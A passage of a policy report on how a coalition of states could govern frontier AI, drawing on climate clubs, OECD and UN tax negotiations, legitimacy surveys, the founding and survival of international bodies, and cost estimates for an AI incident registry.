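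A club can therefore grow quickly once it passes a certain size. Robert Trager hopes his plan to certify countries would work this way. As the last row shows, Chinese open-source models could hinder this growth, because a country that can get a nearly equivalent model from Alibaba without paying for inspectors has less to fear from exclusion.

The members also have to lift the penalty when a country complies. China already faces American chip controls, and the Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November. If Washington intends to keep them whatever China does about safety, the controls give Beijing no reason to accept safety rules. Amodei's coalition has a milder form of the same problem, because a government willing to test its models might still refuse to change how it polices its citizens.

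### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tested the club idea on climate policy, using a computer model that divided the world into 15 regions. Club members had to adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and charged the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Each region then compared its income inside and outside the club.

Without tariffs, Nordhaus found no stable club that cut emissions by more than a minimal amount, because every region was better off leaving and letting the others pay. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff, because complying would have cost them more than the penalty.

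Governments have been reluctant to try this. The G7 founded a Climate Club in December 2022, with the OECD and the International Energy Agency (IEA) providing its secretariat, but the club imposes no tariffs on non-members. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did restrict trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, and every UN member has since joined. The trade restrictions probably helped, although poorer countries also received money to replace the chemicals.

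The comparison between climate clubs and AI is weakest where members depend on outsiders for the technology. Members of a climate club can tax foreign steel and still buy it. If a group of middle powers excluded the United States, the members' own companies would lose access to the best models, and most of the loss from exclusion would fall on the members. Only a club that includes the United States can impose a serious loss on those it excludes, and its other members then have to worry about American export controls themselves.

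Penalties are also harder to keep up. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff slightly benefits the countries that charge it, partly because foreign sellers lower their prices. But refusing to sell chips costs the seller money, so Nvidia, ASML and their governments would always have a reason to make exceptions.

Cuts in emissions add up, so a climate club that covers 90 per cent of the world's emissions can make most of the necessary cuts. An AI club that covers 90 per cent of frontier development could still suffer a disaster because of one developer outside it. Members should therefore not withhold safety warnings to penalise non-members. If a non-member runs an AI agent with a known weakness, the agent can attack members' computers too. Chips, cloud services and early access to models are much better things to reserve for members.

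### Partial membership and China

A coalition can also offer different countries different rights. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposes three levels of participation. Core members would be countries with established institutes and good enough cybersecurity to protect what the Network shares. They would have votes and access to all shared material. Countries whose safety work is just beginning would be associates, which could join working groups and see some of the material but not vote. Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies could take part in particular projects as observers.

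Even core members would not automatically get models before release. Adan and colleagues thought these models too sensitive to share across the Network, and expected companies to prefer separate agreements with the British and American institutes. They would admit companies only as observers and keep them out of discussions about the Network's priorities. They also suggested requiring companies to honour their existing safety commitments before admitting them.

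They described two options for China. Its government could become an associate, which would let the core members cooperate with it on safety without committing to work with it on everything. Britain did something similar at its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings. The other option was for the Network to admit individual scientists or institutions as observers. The candidates included the Shanghai AI Lab, a centre at Tsinghua University, and a think tank inside China's industry ministry that tests AI models. Working groups with a fixed end date would suit them best, because a failed collaboration would end with the project.

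In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which would be a more obvious partner. The American institute aims to counter authoritarian influence, which makes it difficult to give the association even observer status in the International Network, so a new coalition may find it easier to admit the association.

China might not want a junior place. Its experience with two other organisations suggests that the path from junior to full membership matters. China became an observer at the FATF in 2005 and a full member in 2007, after a review of its laws against money laundering. In 2015 it became an "association country" of the IEA, which lets it share data and attend some meetings. It still has no vote there because it does not belong to the OECD.

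An AI coalition that wants China to change its rules should therefore publish the requirements for an associate to become a full member, and not let any single government veto a promotion. American officials would probably resist that, but they would have less reason to object to a short technical project on a common format for incident reports, because their own hotline with Beijing will need such a format anyway.

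## Getting the rules accepted by those who did not write them

Most countries will stay outside a coalition on frontier AI or get only a junior place in it, however the founders choose members. The coalition's rules may still affect which models those countries can buy and whether anyone warns them about an escaped AI agent. Governments that reject the rules can ignore the safety standards, choose not to report attacks, or take the issue to another organisation.

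A government may accept rules because it had a say in them, because it considers the procedure fair and open, or because the results are good. These reasons don't always occur together. A small state may have a seat in a body whose big members settle everything before the meeting. It may also follow the advice of an expert panel on which it has no seat, because the advice is useful.

A coalition nested in an existing organisation inherits its members and procedures, but these make the rules seem inclusive and fair only to states that regard the organisation as theirs. In international tax, for example, more than a hundred states voted to move negotiations to the UN, although many of them had joined the OECD's talks.

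### How the OECD opened its tax work

A multinational company can cut its tax bill by booking profits in a low-tax country, even if its staff and customers are elsewhere. To prevent this, governments have to agree on which country may tax what. Lyla Latif, who teaches law at the University of Nairobi, recounts the history in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*. When the League of Nations discussed the question in the 1920s, nearly all the countries taking part were European, apart from the United States, because most others were under colonial rule. They gave priority to the country where a company is resident over the country where it does business. The OECD kept this emphasis in its model treaty of the 1960s.

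The OECD later tried to bring in the rest of the world. By 2023 its Inclusive Framework had 143 members, including 126 of the UN's 193 member states. Officially, all members took part on an equal footing and decided by consensus. In 2021 nearly all of them agreed on a deal with two parts. One would let countries tax a share of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from customers within their borders. The other was a minimum tax of 15 per cent. If a country charges a multinational less, other countries can collect the difference.

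The General Assembly asked the UN secretary-general to assess how inclusive such arrangements were. The United Nations (2023) published his report that July, and he found several obstacles in the Inclusive Framework:

- A country from outside the OECD had to accept four existing standards before it could join, although it had had no part in writing them.
- It had to pay a yearly fee, which was €21,500 in 2022.
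- If it raised no objection to a proposal, the others counted it as agreeing. A tax ministry with only a few international specialists could therefore consent to something simply because it had not kept up.

The results disappointed many developing countries too. The secretary-general praised the technical quality of the OECD's guidance but found that these countries often did not use it. More than 30 developed countries had adopted certain rules to stop companies exploiting differences between national tax laws, but only one or two developing countries had. Tax officials applying these rules need to know how other countries treat the same transaction. Many governments also thought the new right to tax multinationals covered too few companies, and disliked having to give up their own taxes on digital services in return.

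The UN had a stake in these findings, because they supported a bigger role for it. But according to the same report, the UN's own tax committee also falls short, because its 25 experts serve in a personal capacity and governments have no right to take part. Even so, governments are including provisions from the committee's model in more and more tax treaties, apparently because the experts write rules that poorer countries can administer.

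### The move to the UN

In December 2022 Nigeria, acting for the African Group, got the General Assembly to agree by consensus to begin discussions on tax. That consensus had ended a year later, when the Assembly voted 111 to 46, with 10 abstentions, to start work on a convention (Bloomberg Law, *UN General Assembly Passes Resolution for Tax Framework Treaty*, 2023). Most of the opponents were rich countries. In December 2024 the Assembly approved the terms for the negotiations by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations*, 2024). By then most European governments had switched from opposing the plan to abstaining, perhaps because they expected the talks to go ahead anyway.

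The United States withdrew from both efforts within two weeks. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared in a White House memorandum that the OECD deal had "no force or effect" in the United States. On 3 February, at the first meeting of the UN's negotiating committee, American delegates walked out after saying they would oppose whatever the committee produced.

The OECD's members responded by giving the United States an exemption. The G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to free American multinationals from the minimum tax that other countries impose, and the US Treasury announced in January 2026 that the whole Inclusive Framework had accepted this, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*. The Framework then had 147 members, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum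 tax package*, so seven governments had settled the main point half a year before the other 140 agreed. Countries can still collect a minimum tax on profits earned within their own borders. *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026) considers the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax.

At the UN the other countries carried on without the United States, but they disagreed about voting. France and four other European countries proposed that the committee take all decisions by consensus. Ghana replied that this would leave developing countries at the periphery. The committee rejected the proposal by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025). The committee must still try for consensus first. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt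 a protocol, an additional agreement on a particular subject. The 98 countries cast 70 per cent of the votes that day, which would be enough to adopt a protocol.

The countries that lost the vote then questioned whether others would accept the outcome. Japan dissociated itself from the decision, and Switzerland feared that it would split the world's tax rules. Most countries considered the procedure fair, but the rest saw it as a way to outvote them. Their objections matter because many large multinationals have their headquarters in these countries, which can refuse to ratify the convention.

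In August 2026 delegates went through the first full draft of the UN tax convention article by article. OECD countries wanted it to recognise existing agreements on exchanging tax information. Kenya answered that many UN members had not taken part in writing those rules, as IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports. The sixth round of talks began in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. According to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*, governments plan three more sessions in the first half of 2027 and a vote that September, when a simple majority will be enough to adopt the convention.

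They have not yet settled how the convention's future parties will take decisions. *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions* (Pinner, 2026) reported that the African Group wants a simple majority there too. In *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (Internazionale, 2026), the economist Thomas Piketty predicts that the convention will apply even if the United States stays out, because the global majority will not give rich countries a veto. It may well apply among its members, but some experts quoted by Valori expect a "tax jungle" in which the North and the South follow different rules.

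### What this means for AI work at the OECD

If the founders of an incident registry at the OECD agreed among themselves on what counts as an incident, how fast to report it and who may see the reports, and only then invited Kenya to join, Kenya could refuse, as it did on tax. The founders can avoid this fairly easily by inviting countries like Kenya before they write the rules. They should also count a country as agreeing only when it says so.

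Conditions of entry are harder to get right, because a registry needs members that can keep secrets. The OECD's arrangements for exchanging bank data among tax authorities have a similar problem. Some developing countries that qualified have used the data successfully against wealthy residents. Many others cannot meet the confidentiality standards, or cannot supply the same kind of data in return. An AI registry with the same conditions would shut out countries that badly need its warnings. It could instead tell every government which software to repair, and share the details of the attack only with those that have secure systems. It should not require reports in return, since a country without AI developers may have few to offer.

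Developing countries have less to gain from moving AI safety to the UN than they had from moving tax there. Any country can tax business done on its territory. Tove Maria Ryding of the campaign network Eurodad points out in its *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* that American companies doing business abroad have to follow the rules there, whatever Washington thinks. A UN majority could also set up an AI registry, but it could not make American or Chinese developers report to it.

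An AI coalition at the OECD is therefore less likely to lose its work to the UN. Governments could still stop cooperating with it, for instance by no longer reporting attacks or by choosing to work with China's World AI Cooperation Organization instead.

The American exemption is a further warning. If the OECD's members agreed on a duty to report AI incidents and then excused American developers to keep the United States in the programme, the duty would apply to every other country but not to most of the leading developers. A weaker duty that applies to everyone would be a better starting point.

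### What surveys show about trust

Voters matter too, because their parliaments ratify treaties and pay for international bodies. Political scientists often divide the sources of legitimacy into procedure, including who takes part, and performance. Fritz Scharpf introduced a similar distinction between "input" and "output" in debates about the European Union.

To find out which matters more, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read a sentence crediting an organisation with a good quality, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. The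 researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so they could attribute differences in average confidence to the sentences. They did this separately for the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| Quality described | Kind | Average rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
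| Efficient decisions | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decisions | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | Performance | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. The three sentences about procedure raised confidence by 0.38 points on average and the three about performance by 0.43, so a coalition can't rely on procedure or performance alone. The effects are small, but each came from a single sentence. Dellmuth and colleagues also note that people respond more strongly to bad news than to good, so a secretive body could lose more trust than an open one gains.

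An equal say had the smallest effect, although African governments fought hardest for it in the tax talks. A vote helps a government get what it wants, but a survey participant gains nothing personally from it. The findings also varied by subject. For the IMF, every quality except an equal say had a significant effect. For military conflict, only openness and the effects on democracy did, and for climate change, none did, though the smaller groups made effects harder to detect. It is hard to say which of these subjects AI safety most resembles.

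In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between arrangements for regulating AI that differed in several features. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international approaches to national ones. This is encouraging for a coalition, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer an agency at the OECD or one at the UN, since both would count as international.

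The public also seems fairly relaxed about how democratic international bodies are. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024), which drew on experiments with around 42,000 people in 17 countries, reports that most did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. So the strongest resistance to a small coalition will probably come from governments and campaigners.

Officials and activists who work with such bodies appear to care more about membership. Hjerpe and Nasiritousi collected nearly a thousand responses from governmental and non-governmental participants in UN climate conferences. According to Linköping University, the participants preferred state-led negotiations open to many countries, like the UN's, and support for small clubs was weak in all parts of the world. People who attend UN conferences may like the UN more than their colleagues at home do, but many of the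 same people would also negotiate over a new institution.

### Why developing countries distrust safety clubs

Many developing countries fear that a few rich states will write AI rules for everyone, then use safety as a reason to keep the technology for themselves. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, and that equitable access was among the most prominent issues. Two days after the September Call, the Security Council heard from several heads of AI companies. Gabriela Ramos complained in an essay for IPS Journal that nobody from the Global South spoke, apart from the representatives of member countries.

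Their fear about access has a precedent in nuclear policy. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a group of exporters agreed among themselves to restrict what they sold. They had good reasons, but many developing countries thought the exporters had changed the bargain without asking them. Robert Trager's plan to withhold chips and advanced models from uncertified countries could provoke the same complaint.

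Supporters of a small coalition reply that the few states able to create the risk should act first. These states have the experts, they can agree faster, and the duties fall mainly on their own companies. Supporters also argue that waiting for 193 governments would leave poor countries, like everyone else, exposed to accidents.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, weighed this trade-off for three possible groups that could write safety standards:

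| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all rich | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A broad range of countries | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are Fort's judgement, not measurements, but they match what happened in tax, where the OECD had the better technical staff and the UN had wider support. She would use all three groups at once. The small one could set safety thresholds for frontier models, the group with both powers could agree on incident response plans, and the broad one could work on shared methods for interpreting how models reach their outputs.

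The supporters' reply is convincing for rules that members apply to their own developers. Ghana loses nothing if the United States makes OpenAI contain its agents better, so it has little reason to demand a vote on it. The reply is much less convincing for rules that determine whether Ghana can buy chips. Powerful states have enforced financial blacklists on countries that had no say in them, so a club can sometimes make outsiders comply with rules they don't accept. An AI club would find this harder while outsiders can download capable Chinese models. The more a rule would harm outsiders, the more say the coalition should give them before adopting it.

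A coalition that acts first will also need a broader agreement later. *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* argues that climate clubs are unlikely to overcome the obstacles to an ambitious global deal but can help the great powers bargain within wider negotiations. A small AI coalition could help in the same way, provided its members treat their first rules as a draft that others may change.

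### What a coalition can offer outsiders

The coalition could give seats to the states that did not write the rules, but a hundred more seats would make a registry slow and prone to leaks. Instead, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could each choose a few countries to represent their regions, and the coalition could pay for those countries' experts. These countries need seats in the group that drafts the standards and enough time to consult at home. Emergency decisions cannot wait for this consultation, so all members should agree beforehand on who may make them.

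Open accession means that any country that meets published conditions can join. Each condition should be necessary for the coalition's work, such as having a law that makes developers report incidents or a secure channel for receiving warnings. Requiring new members to accept every existing standard is harder to justify, because that requirement caused much of the resentment in international tax cooperation. The coalition could ask new members to apply the standards for now, and set a date, perhaps two years ahead, for all members to review them with equal votes. Poorer countries should pay little or no fee.

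A coalition funded by governments can publish its standards for free. ISO and IEC, the two main private bodies that write international technical standards, fund themselves partly by selling them, as Fort explains, so anyone who wants to check a standard usually has to buy it first. If the standards were free, a university in Nairobi or Jakarta could repeat a test on a model with downloadable weights and see whether it got the same result. The coalition would need to withhold only the dangerous test material, as the Canadian institute has proposed.

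Shared evaluation capacity costs the most and would probably do the most good. With money for computing power and a few more engineers, Kenya's institute could run its own tasks in the International Network's joint tests instead of leaving them to Singapore. It could also correct the AI judges' mistakes in Kiswahili. Kenya's government would no longer have to take another country's word that a model was safe for Kenyans to use, and the Network would get more reliable results. The leaders behind the September Call want trusted evaluation in every region, so they could start by funding this.

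None of this would satisfy a government whose main concern is access to chips and models. Such a government would want the same guarantee of access that America's allies need, which only the exporting countries can give. Without that guarantee, the coalition could still offer training and test equipment, but it shouldn't expect developing countries to accept these as a substitute.

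## How long each route takes, and how long the results last

Inviting countries such as Kenya to help write the rules and persuading a host forum's members not to object both take time. A government worried about the next escaped AI agent will want to know how many months each route is likely to take.

The table below gives times in months, counted from when governments first publicly asked others to create the body or met to prepare it. The founding decision is a host's decision, a summit declaration or the first signing of a treaty. A body has working staff once it has people to do its work, even if they are on loan. Its first output is a standard, a test or a report. For a treaty that mainly imposes duties, the table instead uses the date from which members had to comply.

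| Body | Form | First call | Founding decision | Working staff | First output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency (IEA) | Nested | December 1973 | 11 | 11, from the OECD | 11: oil-sharing duties |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Separate, with offices at the OECD | July 1989 | 0 | By 9, from members' ministries | 9: 40 recommendations |
| International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) | Separate | April 2008 | 9 | 14 | By 50: studies of energy costs |
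| Mine Ban Treaty | Separate | October 1996 | 14 | About 60 | 29: duties in force |
| International Network | Separate | May 2024 | 6 | 0, from existing institutes | 6: pilot joint test |
| UN scientific panel | Nested | September 2024 | 11 | 17 | 22: first report |
| Council of Europe convention | Nested | May 2019 | 64 | 0, from the Council | Duties begin only after five ratifications |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Separate | July 2025 | 12 | Still being set up after 16 | None after 16 |

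Some of the starting dates are open to dispute. IRENA's 9 months start in April 2008, when Germany brought governments to Berlin to prepare the agency. Parliamentarians from many countries had already called for such an agency in Bonn in June 2004, and counting from that meeting would give 55 months. The FATF's figure is zero because the G7's leaders proposed and founded it in the same declaration, although their officials had obviously discussed it beforehand.

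The IEA's 11 months also exclude some preparation. In the summer of 1973, before the embargo, OECD members were already discussing how to include the United States and Canada in Europe's oil-sharing plan, according to the IEA's official history. Ministers met in Washington two months after Henry Kissinger's proposal, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, so governments spent most of the 11 months negotiating details.

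Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. More than 15 months later, in November 2026, a Chinese spokesman quoted by Yicai was still talking about getting it running. Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it. There are no reports yet of the third ratification that the treaty needs.

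### Is nesting faster?

Bodies nested in an existing forum did not reach a founding decision sooner than separate ones. The three nested bodies took 11, 11 and 64 months, and the five separate ones took between 0 and 14. The Council of Europe was the slowest, at 64 months, although it already had lawyers and meeting rooms. It spent about the first two and a half years examining whether an AI treaty was feasible and what it might contain.

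A host helps more with finding staff. The IEA could use the OECD's energy experts at once, whereas IRENA had to choose a director and a city before it could hire many people. The Mine Ban Treaty had no support unit of its own for about five years. But the FATF and the International Network, which have no host, also started with borrowed staff. A coalition can get much of this advantage by either route if its members lend it experts.

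Whether a route needs ratification makes a bigger difference to how long it takes. The FATF, the International Network and the UN panel did not need it, and each produced something within 22 months. The Mine Ban Treaty took 15 months from signature to entry into force, including a final six-month waiting period that the treaty required, and IRENA's statute took 18 months.

The IEA's members avoided a similar wait of 14 months by applying their treaty provisionally. They also put only the outline of their long-term energy policy into the treaty and agreed on the detailed programme in 1976. Without these two choices, the IEA's timeline would have been much closer to those of the slower cases.

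Small founding groups also moved quickly. The FATF and the IEA began with 16 members each, and the International Network with ten. According to the U.S. State Department, Kissinger originally proposed a group of oil consumers and producers. But the IEA's founders were all consumers, so they did not have to negotiate with the countries that had just raised the price of oil.

The effects of size and ratification are hard to separate, because these three groups also started work without waiting for parliaments. The UN panel is the only case here with a very large membership and no ratification. Its first report took 22 months, twice as long as the IEA's first duties. Six of those months passed between the General Assembly's decision to create the panel and the vote on its members. This suggests that size slows a body down, but it is only one case.

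A coalition does not seem to need a crisis to set up a body quickly. The two quickest bodies, the FATF and the International Network, did not follow a sudden shock. They also asked little of their members, since the FATF's first recommendations had no penalties attached and the Network's institutes already tested models. The IEA's founders agreed almost as quickly to much harder duties, holding reserves and sharing oil. In the months before, producers had raised the reference price of oil from $2.59 to $11.65 a barrel. So a crisis may matter most when a coalition wants its members to accept demanding duties quickly. The AI incidents of July 2026 have not cost most countries anything comparable.

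Eight hand-picked cases cannot prove any of this, and because all eight reached a founding decision, the table leaves out proposals that failed. In 1948, for example, 53 countries signed the charter of an International Trade Organization, which never opened because the US Congress did not approve it. The investment agreement that India has kept out of the World Trade Organization's rulebook would be a nested case with no end date. Including such failures would make both routes look slower and could change which one looks better.

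The outputs are not equivalent either, since a pilot test of one AI model is much less work than a system for sharing oil. Even the IEA, which had duties in force from the week it was founded, first released oil collectively in January 1991, 16 years after its founding, according to its own account.

With these reservations, the figures give a rough timeline for AI. If the governments behind the September Call moved as fast as the IEA's founders, they would reach a founding decision in August 2027. If ratification then took 14 to 18 months, a treaty would take effect between October 2028 and February 2029. If they used a declaration, or applied the treaty provisionally, they could start in 2027.

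### How many organisations survive

A body that starts quickly may not last. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39 per cent) had ended by 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them had ended within their first ten years.

Of the 218 organisations that ended, 61 were replaced by a successor, 58 were dissolved by their members, 48 lapsed through inactivity, and 40 merged with or into another organisation. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. Successions and mergers account for 46 per cent of the endings, and in those cases another organisation usually took over at least some of the work. The figure of 39 per cent therefore overstates how often cooperation itself collapsed.

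Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found no single cause. Many organisations ended during wars and other upheavals. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of those in existence disappeared. She then used a statistical method that compares how likely different kinds of organisation are to end in any given period:

- Regional organisations in Europe were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, and those in Africa and the Americas about six times.
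- Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end than economic ones. When they did end, a successor or a merger partner often continued their work.
- Security organisations were the most likely to end, provided that one replaced by a successor counts as a survivor.
- Organisations with more members lasted longer. This may be partly because successful organisations attract members.

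A small coalition on frontier AI would share some features with both fragile and durable bodies. Shared evaluation methods are technical work, which tends to last. But a group with few members and one narrow job has little else to sustain it if governments lose interest in that job or its members fall out. Having few founding members helps a coalition start quickly, but could weaken it later unless it admits more countries.

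The IEA avoided this. Its founders gave it a mandate for energy in general, not only oil, and by 1994 its members had never needed to amend the OECD decision that created it. According to the IEA, ministers widened its work in 2015 to give more attention to other fuels and clean technology, and in 2022 they added the minerals that clean technology needs. Its membership has doubled since 1974.

This evidence doesn't settle whether nested bodies last longer than separate ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures mostly describe separate bodies with a treaty. She excluded organisations created by other organisations, because states often join those automatically and may close them for different reasons. She also required a permanent headquarters or secretariat, which excludes loose arrangements like the International Network.

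### Active, dead or barely alive

An organisation can also formally exist while doing very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls such organisations zombies. She measured how active international economic organisations had been since 1950 and found that about 52 per cent of her sample were functioning, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were essentially dead.

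Gray's share of dead organisations is much lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's. Gray studied only economic organisations, covered only the period after the Second World War, and counted organisations that barely function separately, as "zombies". The dead and the zombies together make up almost half of her sample, which is the more relevant figure for a government that cares about results.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. The effect may run in both directions, since talented people also prefer to work for active organisations. Still, an incident registry that kept losing engineers to AI companies could become unable to understand incidents and continue publishing annual reports for years.

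An inactive organisation can resume its work. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of five North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take its presidency, and resumed them in 2012. In a later policy brief for the UN University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past record, which helps members tell a temporary slump from a real decline. For an AI registry, the number of incident reports could fall because models had become safer or because developers had stopped reporting. To tell which, members would have to compare the reports with attacks that victims had discovered themselves.

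### The Global Partnership on AI moves into the OECD

Governments can also restructure a body that isn't working. In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. All the G7 countries except the United States supported it in 2019.

The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020, partly to influence the project and to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). The founders had changed the group's name to GPAI because the Trump administration disliked the original name's similarity to that of the climate panel. The United States also supported basing GPAI at the OECD. GPAI started in June 2020 with 15 members.

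Canada and France wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, but they got a compromise. The OECD hosted the secretariat, while centres in Montreal and Paris organised the experts' work. Other members felt that the two founders controlled everything important.

The arrangement also made the partnership hard to fund, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had let them expect contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind. The budget was therefore uncertain, and staff often left. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in total.

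The members had never settled what GPAI was for, either. Many experts joined believing they would recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries wanted them to produce practical tools and leave policy to governments. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile the OECD's own group of AI experts helped it write a definition of AI and start tracking incidents, and people who wanted results went there.

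In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's own AI policy work. GPAI kept its name, and its experts joined the OECD's network. The combined programme has 44 member countries and can draw on regular dues and voluntary contributions. Brookings expected the merger to solve GPAI's problems with structure, budget and mission, but it published this forecast only two months after the announcement. The OECD could supply a structure and more reliable funding, but it could not by itself make governments agree on how much influence experts should have.

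GPAI's four years outside the OECD's regular work were still useful. It nearly doubled its membership to 29, including India, Brazil, Senegal and Singapore, none of which belongs to the OECD. The merger brought six more non-member countries into the OECD's AI work, which the OECD might have found harder to recruit itself. The merger was also fairly simple, because the secretariat was already at the OECD and GPAI had no treaty to amend.

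### Schengen moves into EU law

In the early 1980s the members of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, disagreed about border checks. Some wanted to abolish them for everyone crossing between member countries, while Britain wanted to keep checking people from outside the Community. In June 1985 France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed their own agreement on a boat near the Luxembourg village of Schengen.

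The founders of Schengen signed their first agreement quickly, but they needed another five years for a detailed convention on visas, police cooperation and a shared database of wanted people. They removed border checks in March 1995, together with Spain and Portugal, almost ten years after the first signature. Going outside the Community let them avoid a veto, but they still had to make their police forces and computer systems work together.

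The Schengen states had also prepared to return to the Community framework. Only Community members could join their convention, and its rules applied only where they were compatible with Community law. By 1997, 13 of the EU's 15 members had signed up. The Treaty of Amsterdam then brought the Schengen rules into EU law from May 1999, and the EU's Council took over the secretariat. Britain and Ireland could stay out, so they had little reason to veto the change.

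Countries that joined the EU after 1999 had to accept all the existing Schengen rules, which five governments had started writing on their own. A coalition on AI that later moved into the OECD or the UN could cause the same resentment as the OECD's tax standards did.

### Moving out of a host

A nested programme can also become independent. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, began in 1991 as a pilot programme at the World Bank. Developing countries complained that the Bank's rich shareholders had too much control, and in 1994 the participating governments gave the Facility its own council. If the council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60 per cent of participating countries and from countries that provide 60 per cent of contributions. The World Bank still looks after the money and houses the secretariat.

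The UN Industrial Development Organization took much longer to become a separate agency. The General Assembly created it in 1966 as part of the UN. Governments adopted a constitution for the separate agency in April 1979, but it needed ratification and so did not enter into force until June 1985. The Facility's participants avoided that delay by changing its structure without a new treaty.

Confidentiality would also be a bigger obstacle to moving an AI incident registry than it was for any of these bodies. Developers and governments would have sent it reports on the understanding that only certain people would read them. If the registry moved from the OECD to a separate body, or the other way round, it might have to ask each contributor for permission to transfer the files. Its founders can avoid this by writing into the first reporting agreements that a successor may receive the files if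 it protects them equally well.

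## Two designs worked out for the same coalition

The 20 countries behind the September Call could open an incident registry through an opt-in programme at the OECD (Design A) or through a separate body that they would found by declaration (Design B). In either design, the registry's staff would also write common methods for evaluating frontier models and call a meeting when a model crossed a capability threshold. Published budgets make it possible to estimate the cost of both designs.

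No government has published a plan like this, so many details are assumptions, and the text and tables mark them. Four assumptions apply to both designs:

1. All 20 countries join, and at first nobody else does. The European Commission, which also signed the Call, observes without voting or paying.
2. Officials start drafting in January 2027.
3. The threshold is an event, such as an AI agent escaping from a test or breaking into a government's computers. Any member can then demand a meeting, and the others cannot stop it.
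4. Each country has one vote. Other decisions need a two-thirds majority, which is 14 of the 20, and new duties bind only the countries that accept them.

Thirteen of the 20 states belong to the OECD: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. They would be one vote short of a two-thirds majority, so they would always need at least one of the seven others. If the United States joined later, OECD members would hold 14 of 21 votes, exactly two thirds, and the founders would have to raise the threshold to keep them from deciding alone.

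### Staff and money

We assume the work takes 20 people. Six write and compare evaluation methods, five analyse incidents, and three deal with law, meetings and management. The other six take turns staffing the incident desk around the clock, since a 52-week year has 8,736 hours and a person who works 35 hours a week for 44 weeks covers only 1,540 of them. By comparison, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has up to 40 secretariat staff for 25 jurisdictions.

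The International Forum on TOSSD's *Budget and Work Plan for 2025 and 2026* (2024) is the best guide to costs at the OECD. This small forum compiles statistics on official support for developing countries, and the OECD hosts its secretariat. It budgeted €1.30 million for seven staff in 2025, or about €186,000 each, including about €31,000 per person that goes to the OECD for offices and administration. The FATF spends nearly the same per person. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* reports that it had 71 staff in about 2022, which works out at €182,000 each.

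| Yearly cost in € million | Design A | Design B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, at €155,000 each | 3.1 | 3.7 | The TOSSD forum's direct costs. Assumption: B needs four more people for finance, recruitment and security |
| Extra pay for 11 engineers and analysts | 1.1 | 1.1 | Assumption: €100,000 each |
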